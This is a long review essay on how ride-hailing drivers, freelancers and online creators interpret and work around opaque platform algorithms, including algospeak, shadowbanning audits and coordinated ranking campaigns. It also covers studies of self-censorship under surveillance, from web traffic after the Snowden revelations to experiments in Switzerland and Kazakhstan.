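Ride-hailing drivers get feedback faster than freelancers and have less choice about whom they work for. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) compares the two kinds of work. Cameron drove for a ride-hailing company, called RideHail in the paper, between 2016 and 2019. Over the same period she took notes as a passenger on 112 rides and interviewed 63 drivers. Rahman contributed interviews with 59 freelancers and 18 clients from a freelancing platform, called FindWork, along with 200 anonymised records of messages between freelancers and clients.

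RideHail assigned trips using the driver's rating, distance from the passenger, acceptance and cancellation rates, and vehicle type. Drivers could see their scores but not the matching process. Refusing a trip lowered their acceptance rate, and cancelling after accepting also carried a penalty.

Workers had the most freedom to act before a job began, when customers knew little about them and could not yet rate them. Drivers phoned passengers on the pretext of confirming a name so they could learn the destination, which the app hid. They cancelled if the passenger sounded unpleasant. One driver cancelled after reading "I am in a rush", reasoning that a hurried passenger would resent every yellow light. On FindWork, some freelancers would not start without a promise of five stars, and one bid low in return for such a promise.

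Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022) describes freelancers who, during a job, offered discounts for high ratings or asked a friendly client to split one project into several contracts so that each would bring its own rating. If a job was going badly, some abandoned it without pay. After the job, they could only dispute the rating or give the customer a low one in return, and neither was likely to change anything.

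A single bad rating, which RideHail drivers feared, would barely change the score of a driver with a long record, because the score was an average over the last 500 rides. Replacing a five-star rating with a one-star rating lowers that average by 4/500, or 0.008, which would barely change the last digit of the 4.83 that one driver quoted. A new driver with 20 five-star ratings would fall to 4.81, however, and a driver close to the level at which the company deactivates accounts could lose the account after even a small drop. The fear makes much more sense on FindWork, where the public rating covered only the past six months. A freelancer with three five-star projects and one one-star project in that time would have an average of 4.0.

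Both ratings were simple averages, yet workers on both platforms went to great lengths to protect them. Workers could not predict how customers would rate them. One driver described two passengers on the same shared ride, one satisfied and the other not, and attributed the difference to mood. Publishing the averaging formula would not remove that uncertainty.

Beliefs about location and acceptance have led to bolder tactics. Cameron and Rahman cite reports of clear gaming by drivers who paid friends and relatives to request rides from them, to raise their acceptance rates, and by Amazon couriers who hung phones in trees near distribution centres so that the software would place them closer. In another study they cite, drivers parked where the app could detect them but passengers were unlikely to request a ride, to qualify for guaranteed hourly pay without driving much.

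Other tactics rest on weaker theories. Shamil Zainuddin's *Folk Tradecrafts, Black Boxes and Caches* (IPS Commons, 2023) uses the term "folk tradecraft" for the strategies that workers devise to cope with opaque platforms, which researchers at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies have collected. One driver clears his phone's cache every day to get more jobs. Another keeps each gig-work app on a separate phone, because apps on the same phone "will compete with each other". Zainuddin does not claim to know whether clearing the cache works. It takes a few seconds, so even a slim chance of an extra job could justify it, and the habit can last indefinitely. Extra phones cost money, so drivers have more reason to check whether they bring in more work.

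Fieldworkers can find out what belief led a worker to use a tactic. The platform's records can't show this, because a cancelled trip looks the same in the data whether the driver feared a bad rating, disliked the destination or had a flat tyre. But fieldwork can't show whether the tactic works.

### Pooling tips and data

Drivers could learn more by comparing notes, but many work alone. Asking drivers to recommend others was by far Cameron and Rahman's least productive way of finding interviewees, because most drivers did not know any other drivers. Online forums fill some of this gap. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing over time, cites earlier research on drivers who used them to make sense of how Uber allocated work.

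Freelancers share tips too. Heather, an IT developer interviewed by Bellesia and colleagues, helped a friend replace a broad job title with a specialised one. Heather said the friend rose from fifth to third in a list of specialists "like the next day". Such a quick change is better evidence that the new title helped than a good month after a rewrite would be, but a single case can't rule out coincidence.

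Some groups go beyond exchanging tips and pool their data. Zainuddin describes Driver's Seat, an American cooperative whose app helps drivers work out their hourly earnings after expenses and the best times to log in. Worker Info Exchange, which a British driver started, helps workers retrieve their personal data from platforms. *FairFare* (2025) presents a tool for crowdsourcing ride-hailing data for labour organisers, and *Gig2Gether* (2025) proposes data-sharing to make gig work easier to understand and to unite workers.

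Pooling records helps most with questions that one worker can't answer alone. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* describes drivers in India who suspect that newcomers get better pay, but a driver can't see what a newcomer earns for the same trip. With records from enough drivers, an organiser could compare pay for trips of similar length at similar times. In the simulated loan market, secrecy likewise did less damage when borrowers had more decisions to learn from. The drivers' records would still show only what the platform had done, and could become misleading if it later changed the rule.

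A tip can also lose its value as it spreads. Hanging a phone in a tree moves one courier up the queue, but if every courier does it, the order is as random as before and everyone needs a second phone. Collective action, by contrast, needs many participants. If all the drivers near an airport logged off together, a pricing system that responds to shortages should raise fares. A visible jump within minutes would be stronger evidence for the drivers' theory than anything one driver could produce, especially if they repeated the log-off on several randomly chosen days.

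Workers can also respond collectively without understanding the rule. Gig workers went on strike across Latin America during the Covid-19 pandemic, and former Uber and Lyft drivers in New York have started driver-owned cooperatives.

### Human bosses are opaque too

Employees have always had to guess what a boss wants. A restaurant manager may give the best shifts to favourites and never explain why. Cameron and Rahman describe how conventional service companies monitored workers with mystery shoppers, customer surveys and cameras long before gig platforms existed. Workers resisted covertly. Supermarket cashiers, for example, slowed down or ignored angry customers. If fear and guesswork come from depending on someone else's hidden judgement, the algorithm may add little to them.

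Gig workers themselves described differences between platforms and human managers. One driver said that in a restaurant "you can find the problem [and] solve right away", while on the platform there was only a machine. A freelancer who asked support about a drop in rating received "copy and paste answers". A manager who saw a customer being rude can discount the complaint, while an average rating counts it in full. Rahman also argues that a platform can change the criteria for everybody at once, without notice, while a manager's habits usually change slowly enough for staff to learn them.

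Evidence on perceptions mostly supports the workers. Research cited in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* found that workers consider algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human managers' decisions. Gaskell describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which people were happy with an AI boss while everything ran smoothly, but the relationship quickly deteriorated when they disagreed with it or wanted something changed. Couriers for Wolt, a food delivery app, saw its algorithmic management as less "harsh" and "despotic" than Uber's, which suggests that some of the resentment is about how a particular company treats people.

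None of the fieldwork follows the same workers under a secretive manager and then an opaque scorer, so it can't show how much of the conformity comes from the algorithm. It better supports the narrower claim that workers who have nobody to ask turn to forums, run tests and act cautiously.

Upwork reported suspending 184,914 accounts in one year and says that its staff review every appeal. Suspended freelancers therefore have a human to persuade, but freelancers whose scores fall can lose work long before any suspension. Upwork's *Marketplace Transparency Report* acknowledges that customers found its scores, reviews and badges hard to interpret, and promises a clearer system in 2026. Researchers could reverse the comparison in Rahman's study by interviewing the same freelancers before and after that change. They would need to look mainly at freelancers whose scores barely changed to isolate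 the effect of making the scoring easier to understand.

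## Interviews with creators and records of what they post

Anyone can count a video maker's uploads, read the captions and track the views, whereas records of a freelancer's cancelled contracts stay inside the platform. Researchers can therefore compare what creators say about a ranking system with what they post, and outsiders can test some of the creators' complaints. Creators also get feedback faster than most gig workers, which gives them more evidence for theories about how the system works.

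### Numbers, experiments and gossip

A fall in views is as hard for a creator to explain as a lack of work is for a freelancer. How people interpret it depends partly on how detailed their existing theory of the algorithm is. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users in the United States for seven weeks in 2019. None had worked as an influencer or wanted to.

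DeVito sorts people's theories about algorithms into four levels. At the first, a person believes that an algorithm does something but can't say what. One participant put it down to "internet magic". At the second, people name an effect, such as the platform picking which posts their friends see. At the third, they list several factors, such as likes and posting time. At the fourth, they also say how the factors fit together, for example that a post with many early likes goes to the top of feeds while others go to a small audience.

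When a platform changed, participants with simpler theories mostly waited, watched and adjusted what they already did. One tried new kinds of post, reposts and more frequent posting when their audience seemed to shrink. Participants with more detailed theories tried to influence the algorithm. One believed that Facebook had begun to favour a user's closest friends, so they looked up neglected friends and liked many of their old posts. Having a more detailed theory may not have caused the difference, though. People who care more about a platform have more reason to study it and keep trying, and DeVito found that the participants who fought back against unwelcome changes were closer to the platform than the rest.

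Some of them ran experiments. One participant recruited nine friends to test whether Facebook gave "love" reactions more weight than likes. The ten agreed on a set of friends, pages and groups. Three of them only liked posts from that set, three only "loved" them, three reacted as usual and one did not react at all. The "loved" sources then appeared more often in people's feeds. If the ten had drawn lots for their roles and the type of reaction had no effect, the three who "loved" posts would have had a 1 in 120 chance of seeing the three largest increases. Without a random draw, those three may have had feeds that already favoured the chosen sources.

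Professional creators more often share what they notice with each other. Bishop (2019), in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, interviewed ten British beauty and lifestyle vloggers (video bloggers) and nine people who worked around them, such as talent agents. She also followed more than 30 vloggers online between 2015 and 2018. She uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories and strategies about recommendation algorithms that creators develop and share to keep their views and income steady. One vlogger, Astrid, said she messaged others to ask "are you having a terrible week too?" If everyone's views had fallen, the cause was probably not her own video. That reasoning is sound, but a school holiday could cause a shared fall as easily as a new ranking rule could.

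Viewers can give creators more direct evidence of a change than a fall in views, such as a picture of an inbox with a video missing. Around the start of 2018, many creators suspected that YouTube had begun to filter the inbox that used to show subscribers every new video. The fitness vlogger Carly Rowena polled her Instagram followers on whether her latest video had appeared in their YouTube inboxes. Rachel Levin, an American vlogger, asked fans to post pictures of their inboxes and received 41 images, some of them irrelevant. Bishop argues that the relevant ones showed evidence of a change that YouTube never confirmed.

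Creators have unequal access to this information. The Internet Creators Guild, a creators' association, sold members a log of suspected platform changes for between $75 and $500 a year, which many of the vloggers could not afford. Established vloggers shared tips in closed Facebook groups that admitted people by status or personal connection. This resembles the economic model in which people learn a hidden rule only from others like themselves.

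Gossip can also correct mistakes. Cao, Wen and Liu (2025), in *Algorithmic Gossiping*, analysed 82 diary entries by users. Their preliminary finding is that talking to others turned private hunches into shared theories and broke down some existing biases. But a shared theory may still be untested, especially if everyone heard it from the same person.

### Blaming the algorithm or blaming people

Many creators believe that ranking systems treat people differently according to who they are. Karizat and colleagues found that some TikTok users thought of the algorithm as an "identity strainer" that filters out certain identities (summarised in *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm*, Song, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Users who believed it was suppressing them adjusted their hashtags or boosted one another's posts. *Platform governance at the margins* (Duffy and Meisner, 2022) also examines creators' experiences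 of invisibility. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 10 Black women and non-binary TikTok creators about how their identities affected their experience of moderation.

Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger whom Bishop followed, told her viewers that YouTube's recommendations steered audiences from one white creator to the next. She could not prove this from her own numbers. The white, middle-class vloggers in Bishop's sample tended to report better experiences with the algorithm, which is consistent with her claim but doesn't prove it. A system that recommends whatever similar viewers have watched could produce this pattern without any rule about race, if viewers of white vloggers already tended to watch other white vloggers. Victory would lose views either way, but reducing the effect of viewers' habits would require a different fix from changing a biased rule.

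How people respond to a change on a platform is associated with what they blame for it. In June 2026 the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu launched a World Cup channel, which many users saw as an attempt to attract men to a mostly female platform. Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, analysed 262 comments from eight popular discussions of the change. Of these, 70 gave both a cause and a response. Commenters who blamed the algorithm mostly proposed technical fixes, such as filtering content or retraining one's feed. Those who blamed other users more often proposed blocking, confronting or educating them. The association was strong, at 0.58 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). But the explanation may not have come first, since people who prefer technical fixes may also be quicker to see technical causes.

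Commenters also disagreed about how the algorithm worked. One man wrote that a single click on "not interested" removed a kind of post almost completely, while another user had clicked it at least 50 times and still saw football. Both could be right, because Xiaohongshu builds each user's feed from that user's own history. Zhou and Zhou studied commenters, not creators specifically, but creators face the same problem when they share tips, since a tip that worked for one channel's audience may fail for another's.

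### Changing the format

Creators' beliefs about the algorithm affect what they make and how often they post. One of the vloggers Bishop followed worried on Twitter that she was choosing quantity over quality. Another reassured her that, according to something in YouTube's "playbook", the algorithm rewarded 15 minutes of uploads a week. Both had large followings, so the advice reached many other people too.

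The belief that YouTube favours beauty videos had a larger effect. Melanie, a successful vlogger, told Bishop that she had started with beauty because people said such videos would do well, although she had other interests. Astrid, who mostly talks about books, sometimes added a video about the contents of her bag or a tour of her room because, she said, these got about five times as many views. She was probably right, but if viewers simply prefer such videos, a ranking system that treated all topics equally would produce the same gap. Creators benefit from the switch under either explanation, so a mistaken theory of the algorithm can last as long as it leads them to make what audiences want.

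According to *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), earlier research found that some creators made more provocative posts because they thought algorithms favoured controversy, and that some thought even toxic comments helped a post. A creator who believes toxic comments help has a reason to leave hate speech under a video, whether or not the belief is true.

Interviews can't show how many channels changed their habits after hearing a rumour. Researchers could measure this with upload records by comparing weekly minutes of video before and after the rumour spread, and doing the same for channels whose owners were unlikely to have heard it.

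Wan and colleagues, whose research Zhou and Zhou describe, analysed 5,800 posts on Xiaohongshu and interviewed 24 active users. Women were adding hashtags such as #Baby Supplemental Food to unrelated posts because they believed the tags would steer the posts away from men. The interviews explained tags that would otherwise have looked like spam or carelessness, and the posts provided a record of what people actually posted, which interviews alone could not. The women changed the tactic once the hashtags became widely known. They were giving up some reach to avoid harassment, so not every creator wants as many views as possible.

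### Substitute words

Algospeak is the use of altered or substitute words to get past automated moderation. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) lists several kinds: breaking up a word with spaces, swapping it for an emoji, misspelling it, or replacing it with something that sounds similar. "Dead" becomes "unalive", "sexy" becomes "seggsy", "LGBT" becomes "leg booty", and the LGBTQ+ community becomes the "alphabet mafia".

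*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven large language models on 700 examples built from 20 base sentences, with five levels of disguise. As the disguise increased, the models detected the hidden meaning less often, but the altered words also became harder to understand. The study used constructed examples and tested models rather than people, so the exact trade-off may differ for regular viewers, who learn a community's code, though a newcomer looking for help with suicidal thoughts may not know it.

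Whether algospeak counts as gaming depends on the post. Disguising a threat hides what the filter is meant to catch, but writing "unalive" in a video about preventing suicide may correct the filter's mistake, because the post was never harmful.

Creators seldom find out whether a substitution was necessary. A video that does well with "unalive" might have done just as well with "dead", but its success gives the creator a reason to keep the substitute and no reason to test the ordinary word. Like the Singapore driver's daily cache-clearing, the habit takes little effort to keep or copy. Counting posts with substitute words therefore overstates how much creators fear being penalised, since people may use a substitute only because it has become slang.

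*Interpretive Labor and the Embodied Cost of Folk Theories*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that fan creators on Chinese platforms often found working around censorship physically and emotionally draining, even when they were skilled at it. DeVito's participants regarded adapting to platforms as work. One set a limit of an hour for learning each change, and another's first reaction to news of a change was "oh no, not again".

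### Topics and people that disappear

When people drop a topic, they leave no posts to count, so research on this relies mostly on what they say. One of DeVito's participants sharply cut back their use of Facebook because they believed its moderators were more likely to suspend people from marginalised groups who defended themselves against harassment. This is a chilling effect if it kept the person from posting things the rules allow. Another participant left Tumblr after it banned nudity, which is a response to a published rule rather than a hidden one.

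Experiments on moderation suggest that people must notice a penalty before it changes what they write. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering offensive content changed who saw it but not how users behaved. The paper describes an earlier study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. When Facebook removed a comment and told its author, the author became less likely to post similar comments. When Facebook hid a comment without notice, the study found no significant effect, though it measured only two outcomes.

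These studies followed ordinary users who had broken rules or come close to it. Professional creators who check their view counts every hour are more likely to notice a loss of reach, but they may also believe one has happened when it has not. They can therefore drop a legitimate topic after an ordinary bad week, while users who don't notice that their insults have been penalised don't change their behaviour in response.

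The people who reacted most strongly, by quitting, are hard to find. Bishop followed vloggers with at least 10,000 subscribers, and only one of her interviewees had stopped making videos. DeVito excluded professionals, but five of the 30 people who completed the first exercise did not finish the study. Zhou and Zhou chose discussions with many comments. None of these samples would include someone who posted three videos, decided that the platform was suppressing them and left. Studies of active creators therefore probably understate how often people give up and overrepresent successful creators, as the interviews with freelancers did. They may also overstate how much the average creator thinks about algorithms, because people with strong theories have more to say in an interview.

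### Shadowbanning

A platform shadowbans people when it reduces their reach without telling them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey of how users diagnosed their own shadowbans. The most common methods were noticing a drop in engagement (44%) and checking from a second account (42%). A second account can reveal that a post is completely hidden, but not that the platform is showing it to half as many people.

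Platforms have often denied shadowbanning, though some have described policies that many creators would call shadowbanning. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg described Facebook's policy of reducing the distribution of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the rules. In 2019 and 2020, journalists revealed that TikTok was quietly suppressing some posts. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), a legal review, reports that Google has delisted or downranked sites that infringe copyright since at least 2012, and compares the practice to shadowbanning. Part of the dispute is over what the word means, so both sides can be right. A company may mean that it does not secretly hide whole accounts, while a creator means that a particular post reached fewer people than it should have.

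Audits of Twitter have found less shadowbanning than users suspect. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan ran tests on 2.5 million profiles and argued that much of the public evidence fails once shadowbanning is carefully defined and measured. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly tested about 25,000 US accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. Some real people still have restricted accounts and no way to confirm it.

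Ibrahim and Girmay looked for political suppression on TikTok in April 2026. They tracked 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, collecting 556,946 readings. The accounts took opposing sides on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and US immigration enforcement, though the last topic had too few videos for a useful test. When the researchers compared all the hourly readings for the two sides, the odds of seeing such a large gap in reach by chance appeared to be less than 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead of hourly readings.

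The hourly readings were misleading because they were not independent. A video with few views at noon still has few views at one o'clock, so counting it again adds almost no information. To measure the error, Ibrahim and Girmay shuffled the political labels among accounts at random, which removed any real link between politics and reach. The hourly method still produced a significant difference in 95% of the shuffles, compared with 4% for the account method. Creators make a similar mistake when they treat a long, flat line on one video's chart as repeated proof of suppression.

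Comparing views with followers can also mislead. Among the accounts that covered Trump, one with twice as many followers typically had only about 1.7 times as many views. A creator whose account followed this pattern as it grew would see views per follower fall by 17% with every doubling of followers, even if TikTok treated every post alike. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israeli one, so this measure would make pro-Palestinian accounts look suppressed.

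The one real difference the audit found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian posts received more likes, shares and saves per view than posts from the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that people were mistaking this higher engagement for a sign of suppression. The mistake is understandable, since a modest view count can seem suspicious when viewers are enthusiastic.

The audit can't rule out all suppression. It had only 31 accounts in its comparison on Trump and 25 in the one on Israel and Palestine. The best estimate was close to even, but the margin of error allows for a gap in which an account from the favoured side would get more reach than one from the other side about three times in four. The main test also used each account's median video, so TikTok could have suppressed a minority of an account's posts without changing the result much. And because the audit compared political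 positions, it didn't test whether TikTok suppresses people for their race, gender or sexuality, which is the belief Karizat and colleagues documented.

Experiments inside a platform can settle more, because the platform randomly assigns who gets the algorithm. In a Twitter experiment that Ibrahim and Girmay also describe, Huszár and colleagues estimated that the ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries they studied. Political differences in reach can therefore be real, though outsiders will struggle to measure them. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier outside audits of TikTok reproduced poorly and that their findings held only briefly. TikTok also banned the study's own automated test accounts so quickly in Italy that the researchers could not run their audit there.

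### Steering the ranking together

Some users try to change a ranking instead of adapting to it. *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm* mentions K-pop fans who use group chats to organise liking, sharing and replay campaigns for their idols. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a two-year ethnography, followed 43 core fans who organise such campaigns among much larger groups. TikTok users have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users, of whom 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

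Fedorova and colleagues modelled when inflated ratings can help a recommender learn minority tastes. Their recommender predicts each person's tastes from other people's ratings, but it can learn only the strongest patterns in the data. A majority likes popular items and a minority likes niche ones. If the minority's pattern is too weak, the recommender misses it and shows everyone popular items. Members of the majority can fix this by overrating a niche item, which strengthens the minority's pattern.

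Suppose the recommender learns only patterns with a strength above 5, and the minority's pattern has a strength of 4. A campaign that raises it to 5.8 gets the minority the items they want, while one that raises it to 4.9 has no effect. A campaign can also backfire if its members rate the niche item too highly, because the recommender then classifies them as niche fans and their own recommendations get worse.

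The researchers then trained a recommender on data from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books, and simulated a campaign for ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations improved significantly for readers who would like those books, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the simulated campaign enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, a larger share than real campaigns are likely to reach.

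The platform can also gain, because more accurate recommendations please its users and the extra likes and views give it more chances to sell advertising. The company may therefore have little reason to stop a campaign that participants see as a protest.

Fedorova and colleagues give a method for calculating how far members should raise their ratings, but members must share information to use it. Real groups have to rely on folk theories of the algorithm, which can conflict. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* describes research by Zhao (2025) on Chinese social media users who worked together to make posts more popular. Rival theories led to power struggles within the groups, which made their campaigns less consistent and harder to sustain.

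With the invented numbers, such a split could defeat a campaign even if half its members are right. Suppose the campaign needs every member's help to reach 5.8, and half of them think comments count while the other half think repeat views do. If only repeat views count, the campaign gets half the boost, the pattern reaches 4.9 and nothing changes. The members who were right then see their theory fail, and the others have no reason to adopt it.

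## Studies of self-censorship by people who feel watched

Researchers who study surveillance also have to measure what people don't do. They have done this by comparing web traffic before and after a scandal, and by randomly varying what people read about data collection. Hardly any of these studies involved a scorer. They show how people react to being recorded, so applying them to people who are ranked requires a further inference.

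### Fear of a penalty or doubt about what is normal

The older explanation of the chilling effect, set out by the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer in 1978, is fear of a penalty. People weigh how likely and how severe a punishment would be, and because they can't be sure how a court will rule, some keep quiet even when the law allows them to speak. Economists use the same logic to explain why people hold back. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, later extended Schauer's idea to surveillance, where people fear a loss of privacy as well as a legal penalty.

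Penney, in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), argues that fear of harm is too narrow an explanation for self-censorship. Research gives little support to the idea that people calculate the risk of harm, and fear of harm can't explain why they change their behaviour when they expect none. In some experiments, a picture of watching eyes made people more generous or honest, although they knew nobody was looking. Later reviews cast doubt on this effect in some settings.

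Penney's alternative is conformity under uncertainty. People who don't know whether something is allowed, or whether anyone is watching, do what they think others would do. In a classic demonstration from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still but seemed to move, and in the dark participants had nothing to measure it against. Their answers varied widely when they were alone but converged in groups of three, and they kept to the group's answer when they later did the task alone.

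Sherif's participants had no penalty to fear, and they used other people's answers because those were the best information they had. A freelancer who copies a forum's advice on bidding may be doing so for the same reason. Penney adds a second motive, the wish to avoid disapproval, which is closer to fear.

If people censor themselves out of fear, they should hold back less when the penalty becomes smaller or less likely, whatever others do. If they do it to conform, their behaviour should depend on what they believe others do or think. Penney cites a 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, who reminded some participants that their online activity could be monitored. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion when they thought it was unpopular. This fits the conformity explanation, but people with unpopular opinions may also have more reason to fear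 a penalty.

Levy (2022), in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, welcomes the theory but replies that not everyone can conform. Someone with a criminal record, or whose race or disability makes others see them as out of place, can behave like everybody else and still attract attention. Evading surveillance can make matters worse. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a Black man ran when he noticed police cars, and the US Supreme Court accepted his flight as grounds for suspicion.

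### Web traffic after the NSA revelations

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, that described how the agency monitored online activity. Millions of people learned about the surveillance at about the same time, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million views in all. The topics, which included "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism", came from a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate how likely each topic was to raise privacy concerns. Views fell by nearly 30% after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, and by more for the topics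 rated most sensitive, according to a summary, also titled *Chilling Effects* (2016), from Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed readers' interest at about the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles on terrorism, so part of the fall could be interest returning to normal. The larger fall for sensitive topics is harder to explain this way, unless those topics had been the most prominent in the news.

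Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. Their first draft covered 282 search terms in eleven countries, according to beSpacific's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, and a later version covered 41 countries. Searches fell for terms that might interest a government and for terms people might find embarrassing. The change was small in the United States. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistician's blog post, called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Total searches were growing, and searches for the sensitive terms dipped slightly.

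According to Priceonomics, users abroad searched less for personal topics such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. The American pattern fits fear of a specific watcher, because people cut back on searches that a security agency might care about but not on those that might embarrass them in front of friends. The pattern abroad fits less well, since the NSA had no obvious interest in a foreigner's dating life.

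Some of the missing searches may have moved elsewhere. Another study, by Rosso and colleagues, found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose sharply from June 2013. People who switched search engines to look up the same thing were protecting their privacy rather than giving up a lawful activity, but Google's totals don't show how many people did each.

### Six weeks of news stories about data collection

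A scandal happens once and reaches almost everyone, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues instead chose at random which participants saw many small reminders of surveillance. They recruited internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for what they described as a study of online news. Over six weeks in autumn 2023, participants received 19 prompts, one every three days. The analysis covers the 827 people who completed at least 12.

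Each prompt showed a notification and then a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version about data collection and a 30% chance of getting one that left it out. For example, one version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear the data could be used against them under new abortion bans, while the other covered only a ban. Participants then answered questions about the same topic. The researchers dropped two of the 19 topics because the data-collection version had not made people feel more watched.

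| Activity | What participants did | Effect of the data-collection version | Link with total exposure over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Rated their comfort from 1 to 5 | Comfort fell by 0.17 points | Not significant |
| Searching for information | Searched and pasted in a link, or said they were not comfortable searching | Odds of being comfortable multiplied by 0.87 | Lower comfort |
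| Disclosing personal information | Answered a personal question, or declined to | Odds of answering multiplied by 0.77 | Not significant |

These effects are small. If someone had an 80% chance of being comfortable with a search, the data-collection version would lower it to about 78%. An 80% chance of answering a personal question would fall to about 75%. The drop of 0.17 in comfort with sharing opinions is about half the gap between women and men, which was 0.36. That comfort also rose by about 0.013 with each prompt, or more than 0.2 over the six weeks, perhaps because participants got used to the questions.

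People's reactions also varied. Festic and colleagues estimate that individual effects on opinion-sharing ranged from a fall of about 0.50 to a rise of 0.17. If the reactions followed a bell curve, about one person in six became more comfortable after reading about data collection. The researchers suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by asserting it.

The study mostly measured how comfortable people said they were. Nobody posted an opinion, so the first measure records only how participants thought they would feel. The other two are closer to behaviour, because people did the search or answered the question, but they gave their answers to a university they trusted. In follow-up focus groups with 33 participants, some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study. The focus groups can't confirm this, since people may also misjudge their own restraint.

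It is also unclear why comfort fell. The data-collection version raised agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the size of the fall in comfort with sharing opinions. Participants may have felt no more watched in general but learned that a particular topic was risky. The period-tracking article, for instance, gave them a specific reason for caution. That would be more like a creator hearing that a certain word gets videos suppressed than a general feeling of being watched.

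How often people saw the data-collection version was not reliably linked to their comfort, but the study had little chance of detecting such a link. Everyone had the same 70% chance of seeing that version at each prompt, so most people saw it about 13 times and few saw it much more or less often. For opinion-sharing, the estimated difference between never and always seeing it was 0.42 points, but the margin of error includes zero, the immediate effect of 0.17 and much larger effects. The results therefore don't show whether the effect of the reminders builds up or wears off.

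Levy's argument suggests that some groups should react more strongly than others. Festic and colleagues found that women, older people and less educated people were already less comfortable with searching and sharing opinions, but found no consistent sign that the articles affected them more. The statistical models that would have tested this within individuals for searching and disclosure failed to produce a result. The sample was representative of ordinary internet users, so the study provides little evidence about people with criminal records or others whom Levy expects to be unable to blend in.

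### Does needing to be online protect people?

The answer matters for gig workers and creators, who can't easily stay offline. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, surveyed 898 participants at the end of the same experiment. They asked how often people noticed data collection, whether they expected bad consequences from being active online, and how often the possibility of surveillance deterred them. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), deterrence averaged 2.4 for searching, 3.0 for expressing opinions and 3.2 for disclosing personal information.

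People who more often noticed data collection also reported holding back more, but the link was weak. Expected bad consequences accounted for about 15% of this link for searching, and for no significant part of it in the other two cases. This gives little support to the idea that people hold back mainly because they expect a penalty, although one survey question may be too crude to measure what they expect.

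Neither a felt need to be online nor a sense that others expected it weakened the link. But 87% of respondents felt a strong need to search for information, and fewer than 8% felt one to post opinions or personal details, so the survey had few people to compare on either question. A professional video maker would have been unusual among the respondents. They had also just spent six weeks reading about data collection, so the averages may be higher than for other Swiss internet users.

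### A reminder of surveillance in Kazakhstan

The Swiss participants had no particular reason to expect punishment. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested the effect in Kazakhstan, where punishment was a more real danger. In January 2022, the government had crushed mass protests, killing hundreds of people and arresting thousands. In November 2023, Karpa surveyed 5,025 people online, randomly split into three groups. One group read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, one read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and one read only standard instructions.

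All respondents were then asked whether protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were justified, with "prefer not to answer" as an option. About 31% of those who saw no reminder chose that option, and the surveillance reminder raised the share by 3.3 percentage points. The increase came mainly from the question about protest, the most dangerous of the three. The reminder showed no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week.

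Researchers can directly observe whether someone declines to answer, so this result doesn't depend on people's own reports of how cautious they are. It may still understate self-censorship, because a frightened person could give the approved answer instead of refusing.

The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, who were more willing to answer overall, and by only 0.9 points among those who did not. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which topics are dangerous, but also notes that many of the others may already have been holding back as much as they ever would. If knowing more does help people judge what to avoid, telling them more about a scorer could make their self-censorship more accurate instead of reducing it.

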